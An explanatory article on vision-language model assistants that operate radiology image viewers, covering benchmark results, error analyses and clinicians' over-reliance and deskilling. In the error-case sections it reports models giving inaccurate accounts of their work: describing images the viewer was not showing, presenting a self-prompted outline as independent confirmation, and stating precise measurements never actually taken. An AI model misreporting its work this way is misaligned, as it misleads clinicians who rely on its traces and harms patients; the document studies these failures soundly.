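# Automating image-viewer steps in radiology: over-reliance, loss of skill and oversight

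## What is being automated, and what might clinicians lose?

Radiologists interpret scans in a viewer, the software in which a clinician opens, scrolls, adjusts and measures medical images. A single CT, MRI or PET examination can contain hundreds or thousands of images, and the reader (the clinician who interprets them) has to move through them by hand. Viewer assistants are programs that do some of this work, either on request or unprompted. The newest run on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and produces text, including commands for other software. These assistants can scroll through a scan, pick out the slices that show a tumour, lay one scan over another, and keep a trace, which is a log of their actions, their settings, the state of the viewer and the images they saved.

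When an assistant takes over these steps, clinicians may trust it and its trace more than they should, and over the years they may lose the ability to search a scan and check a result themselves. No study appears to measure skill loss from viewer assistants directly. The nearest evidence comes from computer-aided detection in breast screening, from cytology (the examination of cells under a microscope), from colonoscopy, and from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. How far this evidence applies depends on what a viewer step involves.

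### One PET/CT, from opening to report

A 66-year-old former smoker has a chest X-ray that shows a shadow in his right lung. His doctor orders a PET/CT, which combines two scans in one session. The CT scan measures how strongly each small block of the body absorbs X-rays. This produces a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a volume, which the viewer displays one slice at a time. If each slice is one millimetre thick, the chest alone takes about 300 slices. The scanner's software usually produces several versions of the volume, called series, perhaps one that sharpens the lungs and one that smooths the soft tissue. The clinician reading the scan must first choose which series to open.

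The viewer then turns the numbers into shades of grey. CT values run from about −1,000 for air through 0 for water to over 1,000 for dense bone, far more steps than the eye can tell apart on a screen. The reader sets a window, which is the range of values to spread across the greys. Everything below that range appears black and everything above it white. Common windows run from −1,350 to 150 for lung and from −160 to 240 for soft tissue. On the soft-tissue window most of the lung turns black, and a faint lung nodule can disappear with it. The nodes and vessels in the middle of the chest merge into a nearly uniform white on the lung window. Because each window hides something, the reader goes through the chest at least twice.

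The PET half shows where the body has taken up a radioactive form of glucose, which many tumours consume quickly. PET images are blurry and contain little anatomy, so the reader needs the CT to tell which structure a bright spot belongs to. Registration computes the spatial transform that aligns the two volumes. Fusion displays the aligned volumes as one overlaid image, usually with PET in colour on top of CT in grey. A combined scanner gives a good starting alignment because the patient stays on the same table throughout. But the patient breathes, and the CT takes seconds while the PET takes minutes, so a tumour near the diaphragm can appear slightly higher or lower on the PET than on the CT.

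Suppose the radiologist finds three things: a 3 cm tumour in the right upper lobe with high uptake on PET, a slightly enlarged lymph node beside the windpipe with modest uptake, and a 5 mm nodule in the left lung with none. She measures all three, looks for them on an older CT, and reports the tumour's location and likely stage. Nobody would overlook the tumour, but its stage, and therefore the choice between surgery and other treatment, may depend on the lymph node and the small nodule.

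### The MedCopilot claim

The first version of *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (March 2026), a paper from the Technical University of Munich and partner institutions, described an application called MedCopilot. It could take over "cumbersome viewer interactions, such as fusing modalities or localizing key slices" and leave clinicians to verify the result. A modality is a type of scan, such as CT or PET, and localizing key slices means finding those that show the relevant anatomy or lesion. MedCopilot runs on MedOpenClaw, software that lets a vision-language model operate standard viewers.

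By May the developers had softened this wording. In the revised version they call MedCopilot a demonstration in which the software's actions stay visible for a clinician to inspect, and they disclaim any "evidence of clinical deployment or workflow-efficiency gains". So the paper does not establish that MedCopilot saves time, let alone that it reduces clinicians' skills. The March wording still matters because it clearly describes a tempting division of labour, with the software operating the image viewer and the clinician making the judgements.

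The revised paper gives a reason to doubt that the line falls there. The developers criticise older tests of medical AI for giving a model a few pre-selected images, since this "removes the central difficulty of medical imaging", which is finding the abnormality in a complete study. If picking the slice is the hard part for a model, it is unlikely to be mere handling for a clinician. Turning a scroll wheel 300 times is also tedious, but an assistant that localizes key slices takes over the choice of where to stop as well as the scrolling.

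### Automating a step and automating a diagnosis

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps to identify what the clinician gives up. It divides the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing an action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions within one system.

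In the lung case, choosing a series, scrolling, windowing and picking slices are part of acquiring information. Registering the PET to the CT and measuring the node are analysis. Fusion belongs to both, because it displays the result of the registration as a new image to look at. Calling the node malignant and assigning a cancer stage are decisions, and signing the report or booking a biopsy is action. Health researchers still sort clinical work this way. For instance, the review *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* assigned gathering a patient's drug records to the first stage, spotting discrepancies to the second and resolving them to the third.

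Under this scheme, software automates a diagnosis when it takes over the third stage. MedOpenClaw can also be used this way. In the lung PET/CT task of *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH*, a model has to return the tumour's location, two components of its cancer stage, its tissue type and its grade. MedCopilot, as the developers proposed it in March, would instead automate much of the first two stages and leave the third to the clinician.

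That option is cautious in one respect, since a human makes every diagnostic call, but each stage affects the next. Suppose an assistant ranks slices by how brightly they glow on PET. It will bring up the tumour and probably the node, but it will leave out the 5 mm nodule, because lesions that small often don't show on PET, whatever they consist of. The clinician then looks at a handful of correct images, agrees with all of them, and may report too low a cancer stage. Although the assistant made no diagnosis, its ranking rule rested on a diagnostic assumption, that bright areas are the ones that matter, and this determined what evidence the clinician saw.

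Even a well-chosen slice can mislead when viewed alone. Many findings emerge only across adjacent slices, across different series or across examinations months apart, as MedOpenClaw also notes. A round dot on one CT slice may be a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on. The reader scrolls to find out, because a vessel continues through the neighbouring slices, whereas a nodule stops.

Clinicians who verify the assistant's work therefore have two tasks of very different size. They can check a slice that the assistant picked in seconds, by looking at it. To check that the assistant left nothing out, they have to search the whole study, which is the work they handed over. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI support affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) offers a related explanation for the good results of AI in breast screening and colonoscopy. He suggests that AI helps there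 because the software points at a specific spot, which the clinician can quickly inspect. He labels this a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it. If it is right, clinicians should find it easier to supervise what a viewer assistant shows than what it omits.

### Three ways to miss a lesion

Radiologists also miss things when they work without software, and how they miss them affects which part of the work an assistant can safely take over. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules and sorted the misses into three kinds. In a search error, the eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything. In a decision error, the reader looks at it at length but still does not report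 it.

According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the researchers classed a miss as a recognition error if the gaze stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for under 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if it stayed longer. By that rule, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. These shares are approximate, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view as roughly a third each, across bone, breast and lung images. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* raises the objection that different abnormalities take different lengths of time to recognise, so a single cut-off probably misclassifies some cases. Search errors are easier to establish, because they only require eye-tracking data showing that the gaze never reached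 the nodule.

Those figures come from single X-ray images, where the whole picture is on the screen at once. The pattern is different for volumetric scans, and it varies between types of scan. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a relatively small proportion of misses in lung screening with CT. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, it reports almost no search errors, and most misses were failures of recognition. Errors also vary with how readers search. Some readers of chest CT are "scanners", who move their eyes across a whole slice before going to the next, and others are "drillers", who keep their eyes on one region and scroll through its depth. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* puts search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers.

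An assistant that picks slices mainly affects search errors, and it can reduce or increase them. It can stop at a nodule that the clinician would have scrolled past, but if it never shows her the slices containing a nodule, she will certainly miss it. The potential benefit and harm are both large on chest CT, where search errors seem to be common, and would be much smaller in the colon fly-throughs. In both cases, the clinician still handles recognition and decision, but with images she did not choose.

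### Over-reliance today and lost skill over years

Writers often confuse the terms for what can go wrong when a clinician uses an assistant. Over-reliance means relying on an assistant more than its accuracy on the case at hand warrants. If an assistant is excellent at finding large tumours but poor at finding small nodes, the trust that is sensible for large tumours would be excessive for small nodes.

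Automation bias is the usual sign of over-reliance. Sánchez defines it as a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Here the term also covers readers who fail to look because the assistant flagged nothing. A commission error means acting on an incorrect output from the assistant. For example, the assistant misaligns the two volumes, so a bright spot from inflamed tissue lands on the lymph node and the clinician reports cancer in the node. An omission error means missing something because the assistant did not point to it, as with the 5 mm nodule. Sánchez suggests that a missing alert may do as much damage as an incorrect one, which matters a good deal for software whose main function is to select.

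Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because a machine always did the task. The evidence for deskilling in medicine is thin (Sánchez found one direct study, in colonoscopy), but deskilling is a separate harm from over-reliance, and theorists have long treated it as such. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Parasuraman and colleagues listed complacency and skill degradation as separate potential harms of automation, along with effects on mental workload and the operator's awareness of the situation.

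A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters in practice. Let $a$ be the chance that the assistant's chosen slices include the one with the lesion, and $r$ the chance that the clinician reports a lesion when its slice is in front of her. When the assistant has left the lesion out, let $v$ be the chance that she searches the rest of the study anyway, and $u$ the chance that her own search succeeds. The chance that the lesion gets into the report is then

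$$P = ar + (1-a)vu$$

Over-reliance lowers $v$. Deskilling lowers $u$ and perhaps $r$, though the calculation here leaves $r$ unchanged. With the invented values $a$ = 0.9, $r$ = 0.95 and $u$ = 0.8, a clinician who always searches for herself reports 93.5% of lesions. If she searches in only a quarter of cases, the figure drops to 87.5%. If she always searches but deskilling has halved $u$ to 0.4, it drops to 89.5%.

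With an assistant this good, even a clinician who never searches reports 85.5% of lesions, compared with 80% for one who works alone. Over-reliance therefore does not necessarily make the average result worse than it was without the assistant, but it harms the patients whose lesions the assistant leaves out. If $a$ falls below about 0.84, the clinician who never searches reports fewer lesions than the one who works alone, and would have difficulty noticing the decline.

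$u$ and $v$ need different remedies. A department can raise $v$ almost immediately by requiring readers to search the study before they open the assistant's selection, but that rule cannot restore $u$ right away. For readers who had stopped searching entirely, it would recover 8 lesions in every 100 if their skill were intact and only 4 if it had halved. Practice restores skill, if anything does, but it uses up some of the time savings that made the assistant attractive. Practice also does little to raise $v$, because a highly skilled reader can still decide on a busy afternoon that the five slices on the screen are enough.

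The two harms also need different tests. Researchers can test for over-reliance by inserting wrong or incomplete selections into a reading session and counting how many the clinicians catch. To test for deskilling, they have to remove the assistant and compare how well the clinicians read without it with how well they read before they had it. That comparison can't detect never-skilling, because a trainee who has always worked with an assistant has no earlier unaided performance to compare against.

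## How does a software assistant operate an image viewer, and how often does it fail?

MedOpenClaw, the software behind MedCopilot, connects a separate vision-language model to 3D Slicer, a free research viewer that the US medical-device regulator has not approved. To operate the viewer, the model always sends MedOpenClaw the name of an action and some settings, and MedOpenClaw has 3D Slicer carry out the action.

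The revised *MEDOPENCLAW* paper (May 2026) describes tests in which each radiology case starts with the scans already open. The model gets written instructions, a list of the loaded volumes and screenshots of the three standard views: axial (slices across the body), sagittal (from the side) and coronal (from the front). It then requests an action, such as setting the lung window. 3D Slicer carries out the request and returns the new state of the viewer, usually with a new image, and the model chooses its next action. After 20 rounds, the model must answer based on what it has seen. MedOpenClaw records each request and its result in the trace.

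The permitted actions fall into three groups. Viewer actions are things a reader does with a mouse, such as choosing a series, scrolling, zooming, windowing and overlaying PET on CT. Evidence operations save something for a person to look at later, such as a bookmarked view, an outline or a measurement. Expert tools are heavier programs for jobs like registration and segmentation (outlining a structure in three dimensions).

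3D Slicer also has a built-in console for writing and running Python code, but MedOpenClaw blocks the model from using it. The developers say free-form code would open more routes for an attack, weaken the audit trail and complicate deployment. The audit trail matters most here. A log entry such as "apply the lung window" means the same thing every time, whereas someone would have to study forty lines of newly written code to learn what it did to the images. The restriction also limits the model to the operations the developers thought to provide.

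### A trace for the lung case

A short trace for the former smoker with the 3 cm tumour might look like this. The action names come from MedOpenClaw, but the case and all the numbers are invented.

| Step | Action and settings | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `select_volume`: diagnostic CT | Three standard views |
| 2 | `window_preset`: `ct_lung` | The same views in the lung window |
| 3 | `scroll`: axial, 300 slices, every 10th, as still images | 30 slices |
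| 4 | `set_slice_offset`: axial, −84 mm | A slice through the tumour |
| 5 | `fusion`: CT behind, PET in front, 50% opacity | The overlaid image |
| 6 | `select_volume`: diagnostic CT | The CT alone again |
| 7 | `set_slice_offset`: axial, −84 mm | The tumour slice on CT |
| 8 | `image_coords_to_ras`: a point on the tumour | Position (61, 22, −84) |
| 9 | Final answer | Right upper lobe, no lymph nodes involved, with three key slices and the position |

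The position in step 8 gives distances in millimetres along three axes, which run towards the patient's right, front and head. Anyone with the scan can jump to that point and see whether it lies in the tumour.

Step 3 is the most worrying because it scrolls through all 300 slices of the chest but returns only 30 of them to the model. The 5 mm nodule in the left lung spans about five slices, so sampling every tenth slice would miss it about half the time. The scroll action can return a video instead, but under the instructions for the brain MRI task, the model should prefer still images unless it needs a video. The trace is accurate, but a clinician who reads "scroll, 300 slices" and skips the sampling setting will still believe that the assistant looked at the whole chest.

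The trace also has no entry for the lymph node beside the windpipe, because the assistant never navigated to it. It reported that no nodes were involved after viewing 30 lung-window images, in which the middle of the chest is mostly white. Someone who knows which steps to expect can find this omission in a log. Finding out whether clinicians do notice missing steps requires experiments with people, which a later section covers.

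Hospitals store scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images and their accompanying data. DICOM can also hold parts of the record of an assistant's work. MedOpenClaw, for example, can export an outline as a DICOM segmentation object. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) tested viewer assistants on a lung CT collection that holds radiologists' outlines in the same form, alongside structured reports. These objects preserve a result, such as the position of a tumour's edge, but MedOpenClaw keeps the order of the steps, the viewer states and the screenshots in its own log. A hospital that archived only the outline would therefore lose the record of how the assistant produced it.

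### What MedFlowBench measures

The developers built MedFlowBench, a set of tests that measures how well models use MedOpenClaw. Three of the tests use radiology scans. In the first, the model classifies a brain tumour from several types of MRI (495 cases). The second is the lung PET/CT task from the previous section, posed as five multiple-choice questions (162 cases). In the third, the longitudinal test, the model compares two brain MRI examinations of the same patient made weeks apart and says whether the tumour has disappeared, shrunk, stayed stable or grown (139 cases).

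Each test has a Task score for the answer alone and a Strict score that also requires correct evidence. The brain and lung tests also have a localization score, the share of cases where the model's chosen point falls inside the tumour that experts outlined. Software computes all the scores by comparing the model's output with hidden reference data.

The newest models in the May 2026 version were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their makers have since released successors, which may do better.

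| Model | Brain MRI: Task / Strict / localization | Lung PET/CT: Task / Strict / localization | Longitudinal MRI: Task / Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.96 | 0.50 / 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 / 0.66 / 0.91 | 0.55 / 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.33 / 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.37 / 0.11 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.18 |

On brain MRI, Gemini supported every correct diagnosis with acceptable slices. On lung PET/CT, it earned half the marks for its answers but only 0.14 on the Strict score, which also counts the evidence. That was still the best Strict score of any model on that test. On longitudinal MRI, the best Strict score was 0.18. The three models trained specially for medicine did worse than the general ones, and none of them ever placed its point inside a lung tumour.

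The Strict scores aren't comparable across columns because the evidence rules differ. For the brain, the model names one slice in each of the three directions, and each slice only has to pass through the range that the tumour occupies. For the lung, all three slices have to be right and the chosen point has to lie inside the tumour. The longitudinal test requires no location, only a series of yes-or-no statements about the current scan. The localization scores use the same rule for brain and lung, and Gemini's score drops just as steeply, from 0.96 for the brain to 0.21 for the lung. Tumour size is probably part of the reason, since a brain tumour can fill a good part of a slice, while a lung tumour may be a centimetre or two across.

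The Task scores also need some caution. The brain cases all come from a collection of diffuse gliomas, a family of tumours that spread into the surrounding brain. Only two of the six answer options belong to that family, so a program that always picked the more common one would be right at least half the time without opening a scan. The lung questions, by contrast, are hard to answer even with the scan. Their reference answers come from pathologists who examined the tissue, and a radiologist could not confidently grade a tumour from a PET/CT either. A Task score of 0.50 is therefore hard to judge, but these problems don't explain the low evidence scores, because the tumour is visible on the scan.

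### Right answers with wrong evidence

GPT-5.5 answered the lymph-node staging question correctly in 72% of the lung cases but placed its point inside the tumour in 7%. It may have based its staging answers mostly on what is common in such patients rather than on the scan.

An experiment in the same paper supports this. The developers limited how many viewer actions Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could take on the lung cases, beyond the screenshots it started with. When the limit rose from one action to fifteen, its Localization score rose from 0.02 to 0.30, while its Task score went from 0.55 to 0.52. Looking around the scan helped the model find the tumour, but finding it did not improve the model's answers.

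The developers also tested the models without the viewer, showing them a selection of slices from each scan tiled into one large picture. GPT-5.5 did better this way on brain MRI (Strict 0.79, against 0.66 in the viewer) and on lung PET/CT (0.13, against 0.03), but it failed almost completely on the longitudinal test, where the reader has to match two examinations. Gemini mostly did slightly worse with the tiled picture. For at least some models, then, operating a viewer is not yet an advantage, even on tasks that a radiologist could hardly do without one.

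An assistant might correctly report a tumour in the right upper lobe but attach a slice that shows a scar in the lower lobe. If a clinician checks the slice and sees the scar, she has reason to reject the correct answer, or she has to find the tumour herself, and the assistant has saved her no work. If she glances at the slice and accepts it, her report is correct this time, but the saved image marks the wrong spot for whoever plans the biopsy or measures the tumour again in three months.

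A radiologist checks the evidence to judge how far to trust the assistant's answer. When the answers come largely from what is typical, they will be right for typical patients whether or not the evidence is correct. Over many cases, she may come to believe that bad slices don't matter much, and may then trust a wrong answer about an unusual patient. Only about 28% of the marks Gemini earned for its lung answers came from cases where the evidence was also correct (0.14 out of 0.50). For GPT-5.5, the share was about 5%.

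### One-step tools help more than multi-step ones

If the models are poor at finding tumours, a program that is good at it can do that step for them. The developers added VISTA3D, a deep-learning program that outlines structures in CT scans. The model only has to specify the lung-tumour label, and VISTA3D returns an outline.

On lung PET/CT, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's localization from 0.21 to 0.48, its Strict score from 0.14 to 0.22 and its Task score from 0.50 to 0.61. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, went from almost never finding the tumour to finding it in 36% of cases, but its Strict score stayed at 0.01. A Strict mark also requires three correct slice positions, so the model probably had a good outline but didn't use it in the rest of its evidence.

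Other segmentation tools need more input from the model, such as a starting point inside the tumour. They improved Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's evidence on the lung cases but worsened it on the brain cases. In the March version of the paper, a set of segmentation tools lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.57 on brain MRI and from 0.32 to 0.27 on lung PET/CT. The developers attributed this to inaccurate coordinates, since one of the tools needs a location accurate to the millimetre and the model often supplied one that was off.

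Registration takes several steps that must be done in order. One program computes the transform that aligns the newer scan with the older one, and a second step applies it to the newer scan. The assistant then has to overlay the two scans and check whether they line up. When the developers ran the same MRI case ten times with identical instructions, only three runs completed this sequence. In some runs the model aligned the scans but never checked the overlay. In others it overlaid a scan it had not aligned, or kept selecting and inspecting volumes without finishing. The final images differed visibly from run to run.

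Ten runs of one case give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, and the case involved two MRI examinations made at different times. PET and CT from a combined scanner start out nearly aligned, so the fusion step in the lung trace is much simpler (the next section deals with the misalignment that remains). The radiologist's comparison with an older CT is closer to the task that failed here. Whatever the true failure rate is, the variation between runs matters because a department that gets a good overlay from a single test can't assume the assistant will produce another one for the same case.

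Even completed alignments did little to raise the scores. On longitudinal MRI, aligning the scans did not change the Strict score for either Gemini model and raised it by 0.08, to 0.21, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

### Four cases that went wrong

The developers read individual traces to see how errors arose. In the most instructive case, the model had to compare two brain MRI examinations made 40 weeks apart. It used contrast-enhanced T1 images, on which active tumour often appears bright, and FLAIR images, which highlight swelling and other fluid-rich changes. The model computed one transform for each image type, then instructed the software to apply the T1 transform to the newer T1 image.

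The software instead applied the FLAIR transform to both of the newer images. The model then displayed the two FLAIR images on top of each other. Its written explanation began "Axial and coronal views of the registered CT1 volumes show" (CT1 is its label for contrast-enhanced T1), but the viewer was not displaying those images. The model concluded that the disease was stable. According to the reference label, the patient had a complete response, meaning that the measurable tumour was gone.

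A clinician looking at that display would have seen a tidy overlay with an explanation beside it. To catch the error, she would have had to recognise that the MRI was the wrong type, which a neuroradiologist might do at once but a tired generalist might not. The error was visible in the log, because the model had requested a list of transforms and the reply showed both images attached to the wrong one. But the model's request was itself correct, so a trace of only the assistant's requests would have hidden the fault. A usable trace also has to record what the viewer did.

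In the second case, a lung PET/CT, VISTA3D outlined a tumour in the left upper lobe early on, with the outline's centre within 2 mm of the true centre. The model discarded this result, moved to a slice about 13 cm lower, and picked a point in the right lung by eye. It prompted VISTA3D to outline whatever was there, treated the resulting outline as confirmation, and reported a tumour in the right lower lobe, more than 20 cm from the real one. It also reported no lymph-node involvement, although the patient had it. Only one of its five answers, the grade, was correct.

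The program drew the second outline at the location the model had given it, so the outline was not independent evidence. In the final record, though, it looks like a measurement from a specialised tool that agrees with the assistant. A clinician would see an answer, a slice and an outline that all match, but all three come from one bad guess. She could discover this by checking the trace for what prompted each outline. The trace also contains the earlier, correct outline.

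In another brain MRI comparison, the model marked a rough box on a screenshot of each examination, using exactly the same screen coordinates both times, and converted the boxes into positions in millimetres. From these it reported a lesion of 13.5 by 12.3 mm on the older scan and 18.3 by 19.9 mm on the newer one. The product of the diameters had grown by about 119%, and the model answered that the tumour had progressed. The reference answer was a partial response, meaning that the tumour had shrunk. The model had not traced the edges of the lesion or used a measuring tool, but a busy reader who sees a figure as precise as 18.3 mm has little reason to suspect that.

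In the last case, the model began by aligning two examinations from different dates, as the question required, but then shifted to aligning different image types from the same date. Each step was reasonable in some workflow, but together they no longer answered the question about change over time.

The developers chose these cases to illustrate distinct kinds of error, so they give little indication of how common each kind is. They do show that errors can arise in steps that look routine. Three of the four involve an image or a number that a clinician would normally accept from a viewer without checking.

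### Can the models see, or can't they steer?

In May 2026, Maksudov and colleagues tested ten models on a different viewer, the open-source, browser-based OHIF. Their 655 tasks use chest CT and breast MRI. They scored Execution (whether the model's actions worked, with sensible settings and without waste) separately from Outcome (whether the result was right).

Simple handling was close to perfect. On 60 tasks such as going to a given slice, setting a window or switching series, every model had an Outcome of at least 0.95. The trouble started when the models had to outline a lung nodule. Execution stayed at 89% or more, while Outcome ran from 0 to 25%. Gemini 3 Flash scored the 25%, GPT-5.4 scored 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2%. (Outcome here is an average of how well the model's outline overlaps the radiologists' outline, so 25% doesn't mean that it found a quarter of the nodules.)

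The models failed at this task even though the instructions named the slice to go to, or the range of slices where the nodule was visible. When they had to search for new lesions themselves by comparing two chest CTs, no model got an Outcome above 0.03.

In a parallel version of the outlining task, Maksudov and colleagues gave the models a simulated detector, and Outcome rose to between 69 and 100%. They conclude that the models can operate the viewer but can't see well enough, and suggest that a specialised program should supply the findings while the language model manages the workflow. That seems right, but the simulated detector returned the reference outline itself, so the models only had to copy it onto the right slice. Some of the smaller models still altered it. A real detector misses some nodules and mistakes some blood vessels for nodules, and this experiment can't show how the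 models would handle such errors. The sample was also small, with 22 nodules from 9 patients and one run per task.

Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (June 2026), in *MedCTA*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion, blaming failures much more on control of the tools than on medical perception. Their test has 107 tasks on single medical images and documents, with five tools for jobs like reading text in an image or looking something up. It involves no viewer and no scrolling. The best of 18 models got 31.54% of the final answers right, and none followed a whole sequence of tool steps correctly under the strictest scoring. When the researchers supplied the correct sequence of tools, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 31.32% to 66.40% and GPT-5.4 from 31.54% to 49.50%. GPT-5.4 did better still, at 60.74%, when it answered from the image without any tools.

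Some of the disagreement probably comes from the set-ups. In *MedCTA*, the models had to write out each step in a fixed text format, and 64.2% of the runs had an error in that exchange or in the connection to the model. In *ABRA*, the models called tools through a structured interface, which prevents many such errors, and saw only the tools relevant to the task. The tasks differ too. Outlining a nodule on a known slice takes few steps but requires reading the image accurately, while many of the *MedCTA* questions can be answered from one image if using the tools doesn't cause problems.

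Both problems appear in the MedFlowBench results. On lung PET/CT the models often couldn't find the tumour and did better with VISTA3D, which fits the view that perception is the weak point. Registration failed because the models lost track of the steps. The largest component of the Execution score is the share of actions that ran without an error, and this includes the actions that produced the mismatched fusion display and those that led to the tumour being placed in the wrong lung. A clinician watching an assistant with a high Execution score will see it scroll, window and overlay images smoothly, which is the part it does well.

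*A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026), a small study from Ulm, tests handing perception to a specialised program. The researchers asked models 938 yes-or-no questions about single CT slices, such as whether the liver lies to the left of the spleen. Two small vision-language models scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers then had a trained detector locate the two organs and a fixed rule compare their positions, while the language model only interpreted the question. The better of the two combinations answered 94.1% correctly. Of its 55 errors, 28 came from imprecise organ positions, 12 from organs that the detector missed and 15 from misread questions.

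Each stage left a record, so Abel and colleagues could identify which stage had failed in every case, an advantage over a model that only gives an answer. But they had the correct answers to compare with, which a clinician reading a new scan would not have. Organs are also much easier to detect than lesions, since nearly everyone has a liver in roughly the same place.

### What the scores imply for a clinician who stops searching

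In the earlier formula for the chance that a lesion gets into the report, $a$ was the chance that the assistant's chosen slices include the lesion, and its value of 0.9 was invented. The nearest thing to a measured value of $a$ is the localization score, which was 0.48 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with VISTA3D on lung PET/CT in May 2026.

With that value and the other numbers unchanged, a clinician who always searches the study herself reports about 87% of lesions, compared with 80% without the assistant. If she never searches, she reports about 46%. So even a mediocre assistant could help a careful reader, as long as its wrong slices don't distract her, but relying on it completely would be much worse than working without it.

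The score of 0.48 is only a rough estimate of $a$. It may be too low, because localization requires a point inside the tumour, and a slice can show the tumour even if the assistant's point lands beside it. But the score covers only the main tumour, which a radiologist would rarely overlook anyway. MedFlowBench doesn't test whether the assistant can locate a second, smaller lesion like the 5 mm nodule in the left lung, and $a$ could well be lower for a lesion of that size.

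## Which skills does a reader use when scrolling, aligning and fusing images by hand?

A clinician who still searches the study herself can catch part of what an assistant leaves out, so it matters how much of that search happens in the viewer steps. Some steps, such as opening the right series and setting the lung window, are overhead, and a radiologist would learn as much about the patient if a colleague did them for her. Other steps are part of perceiving, because the reader learns something while doing them that isn't in the end result.

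Scrolling mostly uses perceptual skill. Aligning and fusing images are harder to classify. For most patients, a machine could probably do both unseen without harm, but in some the alignment is wrong, and the diagnosis can then depend on whether anyone checked for the error.

### What a reader picks up while scrolling

An experienced radiologist can form an overall impression of a chest X-ray in one glance, but has to scroll through the slices of a CT volume to form one. *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* describes two kinds of movement. In a full run, the reader scrolls through more than half of the slices, and in an oscillation, the reader goes back and forth over a shorter stretch. When Den Boer and colleagues asked readers to think aloud, the readers mostly noticed the general features of a scan during full runs and analysed them during oscillations.

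When a radiologist first scrolls through the whole scan of the former smoker with the lung tumour, she might see emphysema in both lungs and old scarring at the top, and she would judge any faint dot against that background. An assistant that opens the scan at the tumour skips this step. She can still scroll through the whole scan afterwards, but she would already have a diagnosis in mind.

In *Scanners and drillers*, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2013) introduced the distinction between drillers, who scroll through one quadrant of the lungs at a time, and scanners, who search slice by slice. The drillers found more nodules, covered more of the lung and made fewer search errors.

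One explanation is that fast scrolling makes nodules seem to pop in and out of view, and drillers, who hold their gaze steady, are well placed to notice this movement. *Computational assessment of visual search strategies in volumetric medical images* describes a test of this idea with saliency maps, which are computed predictions of what attracts the eye. Drillers' gaze matched the maps that included change between slices, while scanners' gaze matched the maps that used only the contrast within a slice. The pattern was similar when 19 radiologists searched five chest CTs from real patients.

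If movement guides the reader's eye, an assistant that returns only every tenth slice, as a still image, removes that cue as well as nine-tenths of the slices. This is an inference, since the saliency study did not involve an assistant.

Scrolling style seems to develop with practice. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes a study in which radiologists typically scrolled up and down through a quadrant once before moving to the next. People without medical training changed direction more often, and their patterns varied more.

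It is less certain whether drilling itself improves detection. In Drew and colleagues' study, the drillers tended to read more CT scans per week, so experience may explain part of their advantage. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* also reports an advantage for drillers with faint liver lesions, but in that study the most experienced readers tended to scan. The best strategy may depend on the target. In a conference poster, *When to Drill and When to Scan*, Zhang and Eckstein (2026) used a computer model of an ideal searcher to work out when each strategy works better. A department that wants to preserve unaided search therefore has no settled technique to teach.

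### How much of the lung readers look at

Even a careful reader looks directly at only part of a scan. *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 13 radiologists read 40 chest CTs. The researchers had inserted 157 artificial nodules at random places in the lungs. Each was 5 mm across, the same size as the small nodule in the former smoker's left lung. They counted a part of the lung as searched if it was within about 3 cm of a point the reader had looked at.

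On average, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung in 3 minutes and 16 seconds. The part each reader searched contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, so each reader never looked near 9 to 45% of them. Each reader reported between 47 and 114 nodules (30 to 73%), and those who searched more of the lung tended to find more.

The published ranges allow a closer look at two of the readers. One had 100 nodules in the part of the lung they searched and reported 47. That reader missed 110 nodules in total, and their eyes had never come near 57 of those (52%). The other had 124 nodules in the searched part and reported 103. That reader missed about 54 in total, and about 33 of those (61%) were in unsearched lung. A good pointer could have helped both readers with roughly half their misses or more. They had looked at or near the rest without reporting them.

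The readers searched a quarter of the lung, but even the reader who came near the fewest nodules came near 55% of them. Because the nodules were placed at random, unguided searching would have brought the readers near only about a quarter. Something must have drawn their eyes towards the nodules, probably peripheral vision detecting spots that appeared and vanished as the slices went by. The experiment didn't isolate peripheral vision, but if this explanation is right, the readers also gave some attention to the three-quarters of the lung they didn't search. An assistant that shows only selected slices would then prevent both peripheral and direct viewing of the slices it leaves out.

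In *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues found that radiologists' eye movements and pupil size change when they look straight at a nodule but fail to recognise it. Their visual system had apparently registered something that never reached the report. The finding doesn't help patients yet, but it is another reason to doubt that a saved slice contains everything a reader takes in while scrolling to it.

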